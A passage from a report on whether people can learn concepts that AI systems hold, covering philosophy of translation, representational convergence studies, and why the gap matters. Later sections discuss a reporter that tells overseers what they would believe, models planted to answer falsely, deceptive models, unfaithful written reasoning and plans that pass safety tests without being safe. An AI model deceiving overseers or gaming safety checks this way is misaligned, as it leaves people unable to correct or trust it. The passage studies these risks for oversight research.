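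The weak version could be true even if all of a system's machine-unique knowledge (M−H) were beyond human understanding. Suppose a chess program chooses the same move as a grandmaster in 90 of 100 positions and owes its superhuman strength to the other 10. People could understand most of its behaviour without understanding anything that makes it better than they are.

### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

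In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson attacks the idea that different groups could organise experience with concepts so different that neither group could express the other's. The part of his argument that concerns total failure of translation runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a set of concepts goes with having a language, so two groups have different concepts only if translation between their languages fails.
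2. To recognise some strange activity as speech, we have to attribute detailed beliefs and intentions to the speakers. It seems unlikely that we could do this without translating what they say.
3. Someone might reply that a set of concepts counts as one if it fits all possible evidence. But to fit all possible evidence is just to be true, so a wholly foreign set would have to be largely true and yet untranslatable.
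4. We have no grasp of truth that is independent of translation. To say when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true, an English speaker says that it is true if and only if snow is white, which translates it.

Davidson concludes that we could never have grounds for saying that others have concepts entirely unlike ours.

Davidson also considers a chain of languages in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but English speakers cannot translate Plutonian. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and if they claimed to be, we might wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian.

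Davidson's reply works less well for neural networks. In the relabelling experiment, researchers counted one image classifier's right answers and could tell that another had passed invisible patterns to it, without interpreting either network. Davidson could respond that the networks shared a skill rather than a concept, since nobody had attributed beliefs to them. But one machine could still learn something useful from another that people could not learn.

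The argument about total failure also barely applies to the machines in this report, because nobody claims that their concepts are wholly untranslatable. AlphaZero shares many concepts with chess players. If it also has alien concepts, they are exceptions against a largely shared background, which Davidson allows for: "We can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough".

Davidson's argument about partial failure is more relevant. Suppose a friend sees a ketch, a type of two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, a similar type. The friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. Davidson thinks no general principle or evidence can settle whether the difference is in beliefs or in concepts.

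AlphaZero gives up pieces more readily than people do. It may have a different concept of material, or the same concept but a different estimate of what material is worth. If Davidson is right, there may be no definite answer, so any count of the concepts in M−H depends partly on how researchers choose to describe them. But this doesn't affect whether a player can learn when to give up a piece.

Davidson is also writing about what an interpreter can judge, while the definition of an alien concept is about what a learner could ever grasp. People can learn a concept that their language has no word for, as with *jeong*. Failure to translate a machine's concept today is therefore weak evidence that people could never learn it.

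His examples suggest that people can explain much of an unfamiliar way of thinking in familiar terms. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf argued that the Hopi language could not be matched with English, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. The historian Thomas Kuhn described superseded sciences in modern terms. However, these are all successful explanations, so they provide little evidence about how often people would fail.

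### Deutsch and McGinn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi model their principle on the views of the physicist David Deutsch. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. People have limited memory and think slowly, but they can overcome both limits with time and tools.

Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs if it has enough time and memory. A person with enough paper can likewise work through any program by hand, so a person could in principle do any calculation inside a neural network.

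A person can carry out a calculation without understanding it, though. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that any AI system could be converted into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. Chess experts had this trouble with far smaller decision trees for chess endings. Deutsch's claim is about explanations, and there is no proof for explanations comparable to the one for calculations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave that proof to future work.

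The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if that mind can never form the concepts needed to understand it. A rat, for example, will not grasp what a prime number is, however long someone trains it. Human minds also evolved with particular abilities, so they may be closed to some things. McGinn thought the explanation of how brains produce consciousness was probably one of them.

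Human minds plausibly have limits, but that doesn't tell us where they are. An unsolvable problem looks the same as one nobody has solved yet, and people have eventually solved many that once seemed hopeless. People can also write things down, ask questions and build on what earlier generations worked out, which rats can't do. Deutsch and McGinn mainly disagree about whether these abilities removed the limits on what a mind can grasp or only moved them further out.

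Machines could make the question easier to study. Nobody has the theory of consciousness that McGinn believed to be beyond human understanding, so we can't test whether people can learn it. If a machine solves a problem reliably, we know that a solution exists, and researchers can measure whether people are getting closer to it.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim than McGinn. He argues that some decisions of advanced AI systems have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible to people. His example is a network that judges mortgage applications from 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that also affected the decision, while one that includes all 100 facts and every weight in the network is accurate but too complex for people to understand.

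Yampolskiy's argument depends largely on its requirement of complete accuracy. By that standard, people understand hardly anything, with or without AI. Engineers can understand why a bridge collapsed without tracking the force on every bolt. For machine-unique knowledge, a simplified concept is good enough if people who learn it do better on new cases.

He also compares explanation to compressing a file without losing information. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them. Fewer than 1 in 500 can be shortened by 10 or more digits. If a decision is like an incompressible string, an accurate explanation of it will be as long as a complete description.

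But a useful network, unlike most strings, is not random. The regularities that let it handle new cases also make shorter descriptions possible. The counting argument therefore shows that some conceivable decisions have no short explanation, but it does not show that this is true of the impressive decisions real machines make. If a decision has no shorter description, the machine has no compact idea behind it either, so people would be missing a lot of detail rather than a concept.

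He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have many more, so a person could never fully understand those minds. This seems to assume that understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of that thing's states. But a child who has learned to add understands infinitely many sums without having a mental state for each.

Yampolskiy also predicts that people could not grasp any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another, and 250 is ten standard deviations above the average on the usual scale, so we can't tell from the absence of such scores which concepts people can learn. He does concede that understanding an idea takes less intelligence than coming up with it, which gives some hope that people could follow a machine cleverer than they are.

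His best evidence may be that simple machines provably cannot do everything that more complex ones can. A program with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets match in every possible formula, because deep enough nesting exceeds what it can count. With an unlimited notepad, it can check them all. So a given machine has real limits, but some of them disappear when it gets the right tool, as Deutsch would expect.

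### Too long to hold in mind

Yampolskiy distinguishes explanations that are too long to hold in mind from those that are too complex to understand. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers is difficult only because of its length. Few people could do it in their heads, but anyone who learned long multiplication at school understands the method and can work through it on paper, checking each line.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. The full proof might cover thousands of possible replies by the opponent. A player could check and understand any one of them, and could rely on a computer to check the rest.

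An alien concept would have to be one that people could not grasp even with notes, computers and as much time as they wanted. An example is hard to give, because explaining the concept would show that it wasn't alien.

Some concepts may fall in between, with every step learnable but too many steps for one lifetime. A concept may be simple for a machine only because it builds on many others that people lack. Someone who had to learn 10,000 unfamiliar ideas first, at one a week, would need about 190 years. A research community could divide up the ideas, as mathematicians do with very long proofs, but then no individual would understand the whole.

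Under Deutsch's view, people could understand such a concept in principle, but it is effectively out of reach for someone who has to decide next year whether to trust a machine. Hewitt and colleagues therefore want new words for concepts that a learner could reach with help, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. This helps people learn the next concept, but it doesn't shorten the whole course of study.

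### Do larger models come to represent the world alike?

People would have less to learn from machines if machines tended to arrive at human concepts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are better at finding a representation that works, and that networks favour simple solutions.

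To measure how alike two models are, they check whether the models consider the same things similar. For a vision model and a language model, the steps are:

1. Collect pictures with captions. The main comparison used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia.
2. For each picture, list the 10 other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model.
3. For its caption, list the 10 other captions with the most similar activations in the language model.
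4. Count how many of the same pairs appear on both lists, divide by 10, and average over the whole collection.

If a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, the pair scores 0.2. Two unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models, although no score exceeded 0.16. The score is the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. A score of 0.16 is about 16 times chance, but more than eight of the ten neighbours still differ on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

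Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Comparing two models with 10 layers each produces 100 scores to choose from, and comparing two with 50 layers each produces 2,500. To correct for this, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the pairs and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend in overall similarity largely disappeared. Models still tended to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

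In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object that 1,024 pairs are too few. In such a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing is closer. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million pairs, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, for example, a vision model might find one photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

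*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall in agreement is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that agreement stays stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. But they report that agreement between models of the same kind remained stable in the larger collections, so the stricter test probably doesn't fully explain the fall.

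The most recent evidence is more favourable to convergence. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision model. On pictures with detailed human-written captions, language models with higher scores on a general knowledge test agreed more with the vision model (r = 0.66). The link was weaker with the short, noisy captions from Wikipedia (r = 0.46).

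| Comparison | Average share of neighbours in common |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models, 1,024 pairs | 0.01 |
| Vision and language, highest score in Huh and colleagues | 0.16 |
| Vision and language, 1,024 pairs in Koepke and colleagues | 0.135 |
| The same two models, 15 million pairs | 0.008 |
| Vision and language, good captions in Herbst and colleagues | Above 0.3 |
| Two models of the same kind in Herbst and colleagues | About 0.5 |

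Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between agreement with the vision model and scores on school mathematics problems, although Huh and colleagues had reported one for earlier models. Convergence may therefore be limited to knowledge about things that appear in pictures.

Models may also become easier to translate without becoming alike. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy and Lutterbach, 2026) compared representations of images from two astronomical surveys in five families of models. Larger models improved the match more clearly after the researchers fitted a linear formula to convert one set of representations into the other. If this holds more widely, translation between machines may get easier as they grow, but fitting such a formula to a human mind is harder.

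### From shared concepts to human ones

Agreement between machines does not show that they agree with people, because all strong models could converge on concepts that people lack. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the Platonic hypothesis implies that larger and more capable models should match brain activity more closely if human brains share the same representation.

Huh and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similarities between neural networks and brains, and suggest that this may be because both face similar tasks. But they warn that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble people, which could by itself produce the similarity. The pictures and captions in these comparisons also came from people.

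Huh and colleagues' hypothesis makes no firm prediction about AlphaZero and the retina networks, the best cases of machine-unique knowledge, because those systems are specialised. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks well, and say that specialised systems may use shortcuts or representations detached from reality.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, gives a more direct reason to expect human-like concepts. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarize nearly everything about it that matters from a distance. According to the hypothesis, most of the world has summaries like these, and very different minds will settle on roughly the same ones, including many that people use.

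AlphaZero's rediscovery of human chess concepts fits this well. But which summaries are useful also depends on what a mind can measure and store. A sailor can learn a lot about the weather from wind speed and air pressure, while a weather computer benefits from readings at millions of points. A machine could have all our summaries and many more detailed ones that we have never needed.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap will not close by itself. They accept that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but they think superhuman machines will probably widen it because, by definition, people do not yet know how to do what those machines do. They also expect adversarial examples to persist and say people will not be able to reason about them.

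More capable machines will probably have more knowledge that people lack. But this claim is about what people know now, not what they could learn. Even if people could learn every machine concept, machines might acquire new ones faster than people can study them. The gap would then keep growing, and Explanatory Optimism would still be true.

Adversarial examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. The faint patterns in those pictures show a limit of human eyesight, and people often understand things they cannot see. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but physicists understand it well because their instruments detect it. People might likewise come to understand the patterns by measuring them instead of looking at the pictures.

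### Findings that would favour each side

Each failed attempt to teach people a machine concept adds some evidence that the concept is beyond human understanding, but no number of failures can prove it, because a single later success would show that people can learn it.

The most informative experiment would use a concept that meets the four conditions of the working definition and that networks of several designs can learn from a short list of examples. Researchers would teach it to people in different ways, vary the time and tools available, and compare them with a control group. If people kept improving with more time and better tools, the concept would be too long or unfamiliar to learn quickly, as Deutsch would predict. If people did no better than the control group however much help they had, while each new network learned the concept easily, the result would support McGinn's view.

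It would also help to know how teaching time changes as machines get stronger. If people needed ten hours to learn a typical new concept from one chess program and twelve hours to learn one from a much stronger program, that would be good reason for optimism. If the time doubled with every small gain in strength, many concepts would soon take too long to learn in practice, even if people could in principle learn all of them.

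To test for convergence, researchers could train several game programs separately, without human games, and compare which positions the programs represent as similar with which ones strong players consider similar. If the programs stayed close to the players as they improved beyond human level, that would support the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the programs instead grew more like one another and less like the players, that would support Olah's conjecture that concepts become alien beyond human level. Lomasov and colleagues found that probe accuracy dropped in the deeper layers of a chess model, but this is only a weak hint of such a shift.

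## The reasons for studying the gap, and the objections

Learning a machine's concepts may take years, and some may be impossible for people to learn. Researchers mostly justify the effort by appealing to human agency, science or safety. These arguments are partly independent, since a chess idea could be worth learning even if it made nobody safer.

### Living by knowledge nobody has

Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that machines may reach the frontiers of mathematics, the sciences and the humanities before people do. They warn that this would by default leave people "epistemically disempowered", living in a world built on knowledge that no human understands. The philosopher Edmund Husserl had already complained that the sciences were too specialised for anyone to understand as a whole. With advanced enough AI, perhaps nobody would understand the latest work in even one discipline. If Explanatory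 Optimism is true, people could avoid this by learning what the machines learn.

Kim and colleagues also want people to keep up with machines as the machines improve. They value human understanding for its own sake and for practical uses such as debugging. They are especially concerned about people without technical training, because opaque technologies have often deepened social divisions. In 2025 they recommended starting this work while models were still largely cooperative and most of their knowledge was not yet superhuman. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that this period may be short.

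But people already depend on many things they don't understand, so following a machine's advice without understanding it would be nothing new if the advice works. Passengers fly without knowing any aerodynamics, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

The passenger, however, relies on engineers who do understand aeroplanes and can investigate a crash. Aspirin is a better example for the objection, because doctors used it for decades before anyone understood how it worked. But aspirin was a single drug, and doctors could see whether it helped. A machine's advice on running an economy is much harder to judge by its results.

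Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an AI system that recommends a stock. An investor who knows only that its earlier tips did well can't tell whether the system has detected something about the company or has some aim of its own. An investor who knows the system's reasons can check them. This seems a good reply for important decisions, but it shows only that somebody should understand the reasons. Most people would still rely on experts, as the passenger does, and perhaps nobody needs to understand why a supermarket's program orders extra yoghurt.

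### Teaching concepts to the interpreter

According to Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, a good explanation is faithful to the model, understandable to the person who receives it and effectively communicated. The paper argues that current research concentrates on faithfulness. An accurate account of the yoghurt pattern is little use to a manager who lacks the concept it depends on. Researchers could simplify the account until it fits the manager's concepts, but Ayonrinde proposes giving the manager new ones. The paper calls this concept enrichment and suggests two ways to do it:

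- **Pre-Explanation Learning**, as the name suggests, teaches the concepts before the explanation. The manager might practise picking out past weeks in which the yoghurt pattern was present, and only then read an explanation of the program's orders that refers to it.
- **Mechanistic Socratic Explanation** teaches through questions and answers about the model's mechanisms. The manager might predict next week's order, see that the program ordered more, and ask which part of its internal activity made the difference.

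Learning a concept in advance probably works best when many explanations need it, because people have to learn it only once. A dialogue can start from what a particular person already knows, but every conversation differs, which makes the method hard to test. A dialogue also leaves other people with nothing to examine. Kim and colleagues, who propose a similar kind of dialogue, suggest that the model write a summary at the end for people to check and share.

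Fluent explanations may not meet Michie's ultra-strong standard. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that those written by language models do not. Earlier systems such as Metagol met the standard, but people had to write the explanations by hand.

### Models as microscopes

Olah suggested using models as instruments for learning about the world, an idea that Hubinger's 2019 account of his views calls "microscope AI". Researchers would train a model to predict something, look inside it to find what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. The proposal is also meant to be safer than giving a powerful system control, because the model would never have to make decisions or act.

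Goodfire's Alzheimer's study is a small example, because the researchers found the fragment-length signal inside a model and then tested it without the model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that successful models probably contain knowledge about the world. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which says that it would take a miracle for scientific theories to make accurate new predictions if they were not at least roughly true. Neural networks also predict new cases well, so their representations probably correspond to something real.

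The argument is weaker for networks than for theories, because a network's new cases often closely resemble its training data. For example, it would be no miracle if a classifier did well on new slides because they had the same faint scanner grid as the old ones.

They also say that someone needs only minimal knowledge of proteins to interpret a protein model, and can learn the biology from the model. This seems optimistic. Goodfire's researchers could interpret the nine important features only because they had measured fragment length and could compare the features with it. Without any knowledge of biology, they would probably have had only a list of numbered features.

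A more practical objection is that using a model's predictions may take less work than understanding them. The explanation may also be less accurate than the model. In the mugshot study, the two features people named left most of the network's contribution unexplained, so anyone who only wanted to predict judges' decisions would do better to use the network. A company that waits for an explanation may lose business to one that doesn't. The objection seems right for the supermarket, because sales figures will soon show whether the yoghurt orders have stopped working.

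Predictions are less useful to someone who wants to change something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine that ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, and that a reported attack lets someone predict above-average sales with 85 percent confidence. A shop could use this to decide how much to stock, but causing more shark attacks would not increase its sales. Someone who knows that hot weather brings people to the beach can see why, and can also make predictions for a town nowhere near the sea.

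Science often aims at changes of this kind. A doctor who can predict an illness still needs to know what to treat. An explanation can also save money in the long run, because any laboratory could apply the fragment-length formula without access to the model that suggested it. But companies under pressure from competitors may still decide not to pay for that understanding.

### The diamond in the vault

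The safety argument is that overseers cannot judge a plan's effects if they lack the concepts to understand them. They may approve a harmful plan because everything they know how to check looks fine.

Even when people have the right concepts, they may not be able to find out what a model knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated this in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In their thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery, and people can see inside only through a camera. The system uses a model to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and looks for actions after which the diamond appears to be in place.

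Suppose one sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict the video accurately, the model may have to keep track of the thief and the photograph. Its activations would then contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the predicted video would still appear to show it in place. People already have the concept of a diamond and lack only the fact that this one is gone.

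To find out what the model knows, researchers could train an additional network, called a reporter, to read the model's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on scenes that people have watched and labelled. But at least two kinds of reporter could learn to give the expected answers. An honest reporter would translate what the model knows into an answer, while a belief predictor would answer with what a person watching the video would think.

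| What happened | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Belief predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took the diamond and left a photograph | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training scenes are all like those in the first two rows, the reporters give identical answers, so the researchers cannot tell from the scores which one they have trained. The reporters would give different answers for a scene like the one in the last row, but the people labelling it would be fooled too, so they would answer "yes" and mark the honest reporter wrong.

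Let h(v) be the answer a person gives after watching video v. The researchers train the reporter to match h(v), which is what the belief predictor computes. The honest reporter matches it only when the person is right. If people label 10,000 scenes and make 10 mistakes, the belief predictor matches all 10,000 labels and the honest reporter matches 9,990.

Researchers could investigate the 10 scenes and correct the labels. That would rule out this belief predictor, but not one that predicts what people would conclude after an investigation. Extra cameras or AI assistants make people harder to fool, but a reporter can still learn to predict what the better-informed people would believe.

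This does not prove that training would produce a belief predictor. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, and ordinary training might often produce an honest reporter. But researchers could not tell from the training scores which of the two they had.

### When the model's concepts are different

Researchers could try to break the tie between honest reporters and belief predictors by favouring simpler reporters. If the model has a single direction for "the diamond is in the vault", an honest reporter only has to read it, whereas a belief predictor has to model how people interpret videos. The honest reporter would then be simpler, so this preference would favour it.

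But the model might have no such direction. It could represent the scene as beams of light and thousands of small surfaces, without grouping any of them into a diamond. An honest reporter would have to translate this into human terms, which could be more complicated than predicting that people who see a diamond on a screen will say there is one. A preference for simplicity would then favour the belief predictor. If models instead tend to converge on human concepts, the problem should be easier.

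One could object that overseers don't need to learn the machine's concepts if they have an honest reporter, just as people do business through interpreters without learning the other side's language. The objection is right for questions like the one about the diamond, and a reliable reporter would make studying machine-unique knowledge much less urgent for safety.

However, an honest answer helps only if someone asks the right question. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as safe refrigerants because the compounds were neither poisonous nor flammable. Honest answers to the questions people asked at the time would have been reassuring, because nobody knew to ask about the ozone layer. A broader question, such as "Will this harm anyone?", might have produced a warning, but people would have had to learn new chemistry to check it.

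Overseers could also trust a system because of its record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that there are too many possible inputs for any summary of past behaviour to cover, so it may not apply to an unfamiliar case. A system with aims of its own might also behave well until it had a reason not to. In the vault example, the record would look perfect despite the theft because of the thief's photograph.

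### Attempts to get models to report what they know

Researchers have made some progress on simpler versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They used linear probes to look for the right answers in the models' activations. Their best probe closed 89 percent of the gap in accuracy (measured by AUC) between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So a model can keep a usable representation of the truth while its output is false. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, and none of the questions required concepts that people lack.

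*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe what happens inside them, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. The models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them. This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can use information about itself that an outsider would have to work to get. But the vault problem could return in a new form, since a model might learn to predict the interpretability methods' results, including their mistakes.

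*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an AI assistant on tasks that require knowledge of another network's internal structure, such as predicting what happens when researchers alter part of it. A computer can check these predictions by making the alteration, which partly avoids the need for human labels. But the assistant would probably become superhuman at understanding the network, so people would still have to learn from a machine. The proposal therefore includes designing or training the assistant so that people can extract what it knows.

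Methods for reading activations are improving too. Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey developed the J++ Lens, a version of the Jacobian lens that filters out noisy measurements before averaging them. They report more faithful results on models with 9 to 284 billion parameters. None of these methods guarantees an honest reporter when people cannot check the answer.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a model in conversation may not work if the model is trying to deceive people. For that case they suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. They propose this as future work and have not tested it.

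### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. But this written reasoning may be inaccurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which models did not reliably describe how they reached their answers.

Even a model that reports as accurately as it can has to use human words for its internal concepts, and those words may only approximate them. For example, a model might call a piece of code "safe" when its concept is closer to "passes the tests". The statement could be accurate in the model's sense and still mislead a reader who takes it to mean the code will do no harm.

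Familiar concepts may also relate to one another in ways that contradict what people expect. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes how a machine concept that people lack can cause this. For example, a doctor might expect serious infections to come with fever. A model that has learned to recognise weak immune systems might treat some patients without fever as the most seriously ill, which would look like a mistake to someone who lacked that concept. The paper reports that including the missing concept brought the human and machine representations back into agreement. In such cases, people may need to learn a new concept to understand a sentence made entirely of words they already know.

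*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that slight differences in meaning are unlikely to affect communication much, and that how much difference is acceptable depends on the application. That is probably true of ordinary conversation, but it is less reassuring when a machine searches for the best plan. If two meanings of "safe" agree on 99.9 percent of plans, they disagree on about 100 in 100,000. Those 100 may include the highest-scoring plans, because a plan can often achieve more if it only has to pass the safety tests, not actually be safe.

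In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra, meaning that observers can tell less about what the model is doing from its written reasoning. Concepts that don't match human words could contribute to this, but so could shorter reasoning or the model doing more work without writing it down. The finding makes other ways of learning what a model knows more important, but it is not evidence that the model has concepts people lack.

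### Thin evidence

All three arguments assume that researchers can find out what models know, but the methods for doing so are still unreliable. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that the field must solve many problems before it can deliver many of its scientific and practical benefits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, say that some findings don't carry over to new cases and some causal claims go beyond the evidence. They add that observing a network can establish only associations between its activity and its behaviour. By that standard, the evidence that AlphaZero uses its supposedly new concepts is weaker than the evidence that it uses familiar ones, because the researchers altered its activations only for the familiar ones.

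Brain imaging had similar problems. Small samples and faulty statistics produced false positives, and researchers were too quick to infer a particular mental process from activity in a brain region that takes part in many. Larger samples and better controls are the natural response in both fields.

Some sceptics go further and say that good performance and interpretability inherently conflict. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends judging such claims one at a time instead of dismissing the whole field. With the unit distance proof, for example, people did come to understand a result that experts had failed to reach, although they learned it from the model's written output and not from its activations.

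The thin evidence matters more for some purposes than for others. A scientist who gets a false idea from a model can test it and discard it, and a chess player who gets one may lose a few games. An overseer who trusts a faulty reporter may not discover the mistake until the diamond is gone.

### Learning a machine's mistakes

People who learn from machines may also learn the machines' errors. A player who adopted all of KataGo's judgements would learn to misjudge rings of stones. If most players studied with the same program, fewer people would hold a different view that might help them notice the error.

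Imperfect teaching can still help. AIhub reports that Kim's 2022 talk described an experiment in which people played a game with advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice still helped when the explanations referred to a higher-level goal, and during training such explanations worked as well as perfect ones. But a machine's own errors may be harder to overcome than added noise, because they can be biased the same way every time, and practice would then reinforce the mistake.

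People are better protected from a machine's errors if they learn a concept as an explicit claim, because others can test the claim on cases from outside the machine's training data. For example, court records from another county could show that judges there don't detain people with thin faces more often. An idea that a player has picked up from thousands of examples but cannot state could come from the same kind of error, and it is much harder to check.
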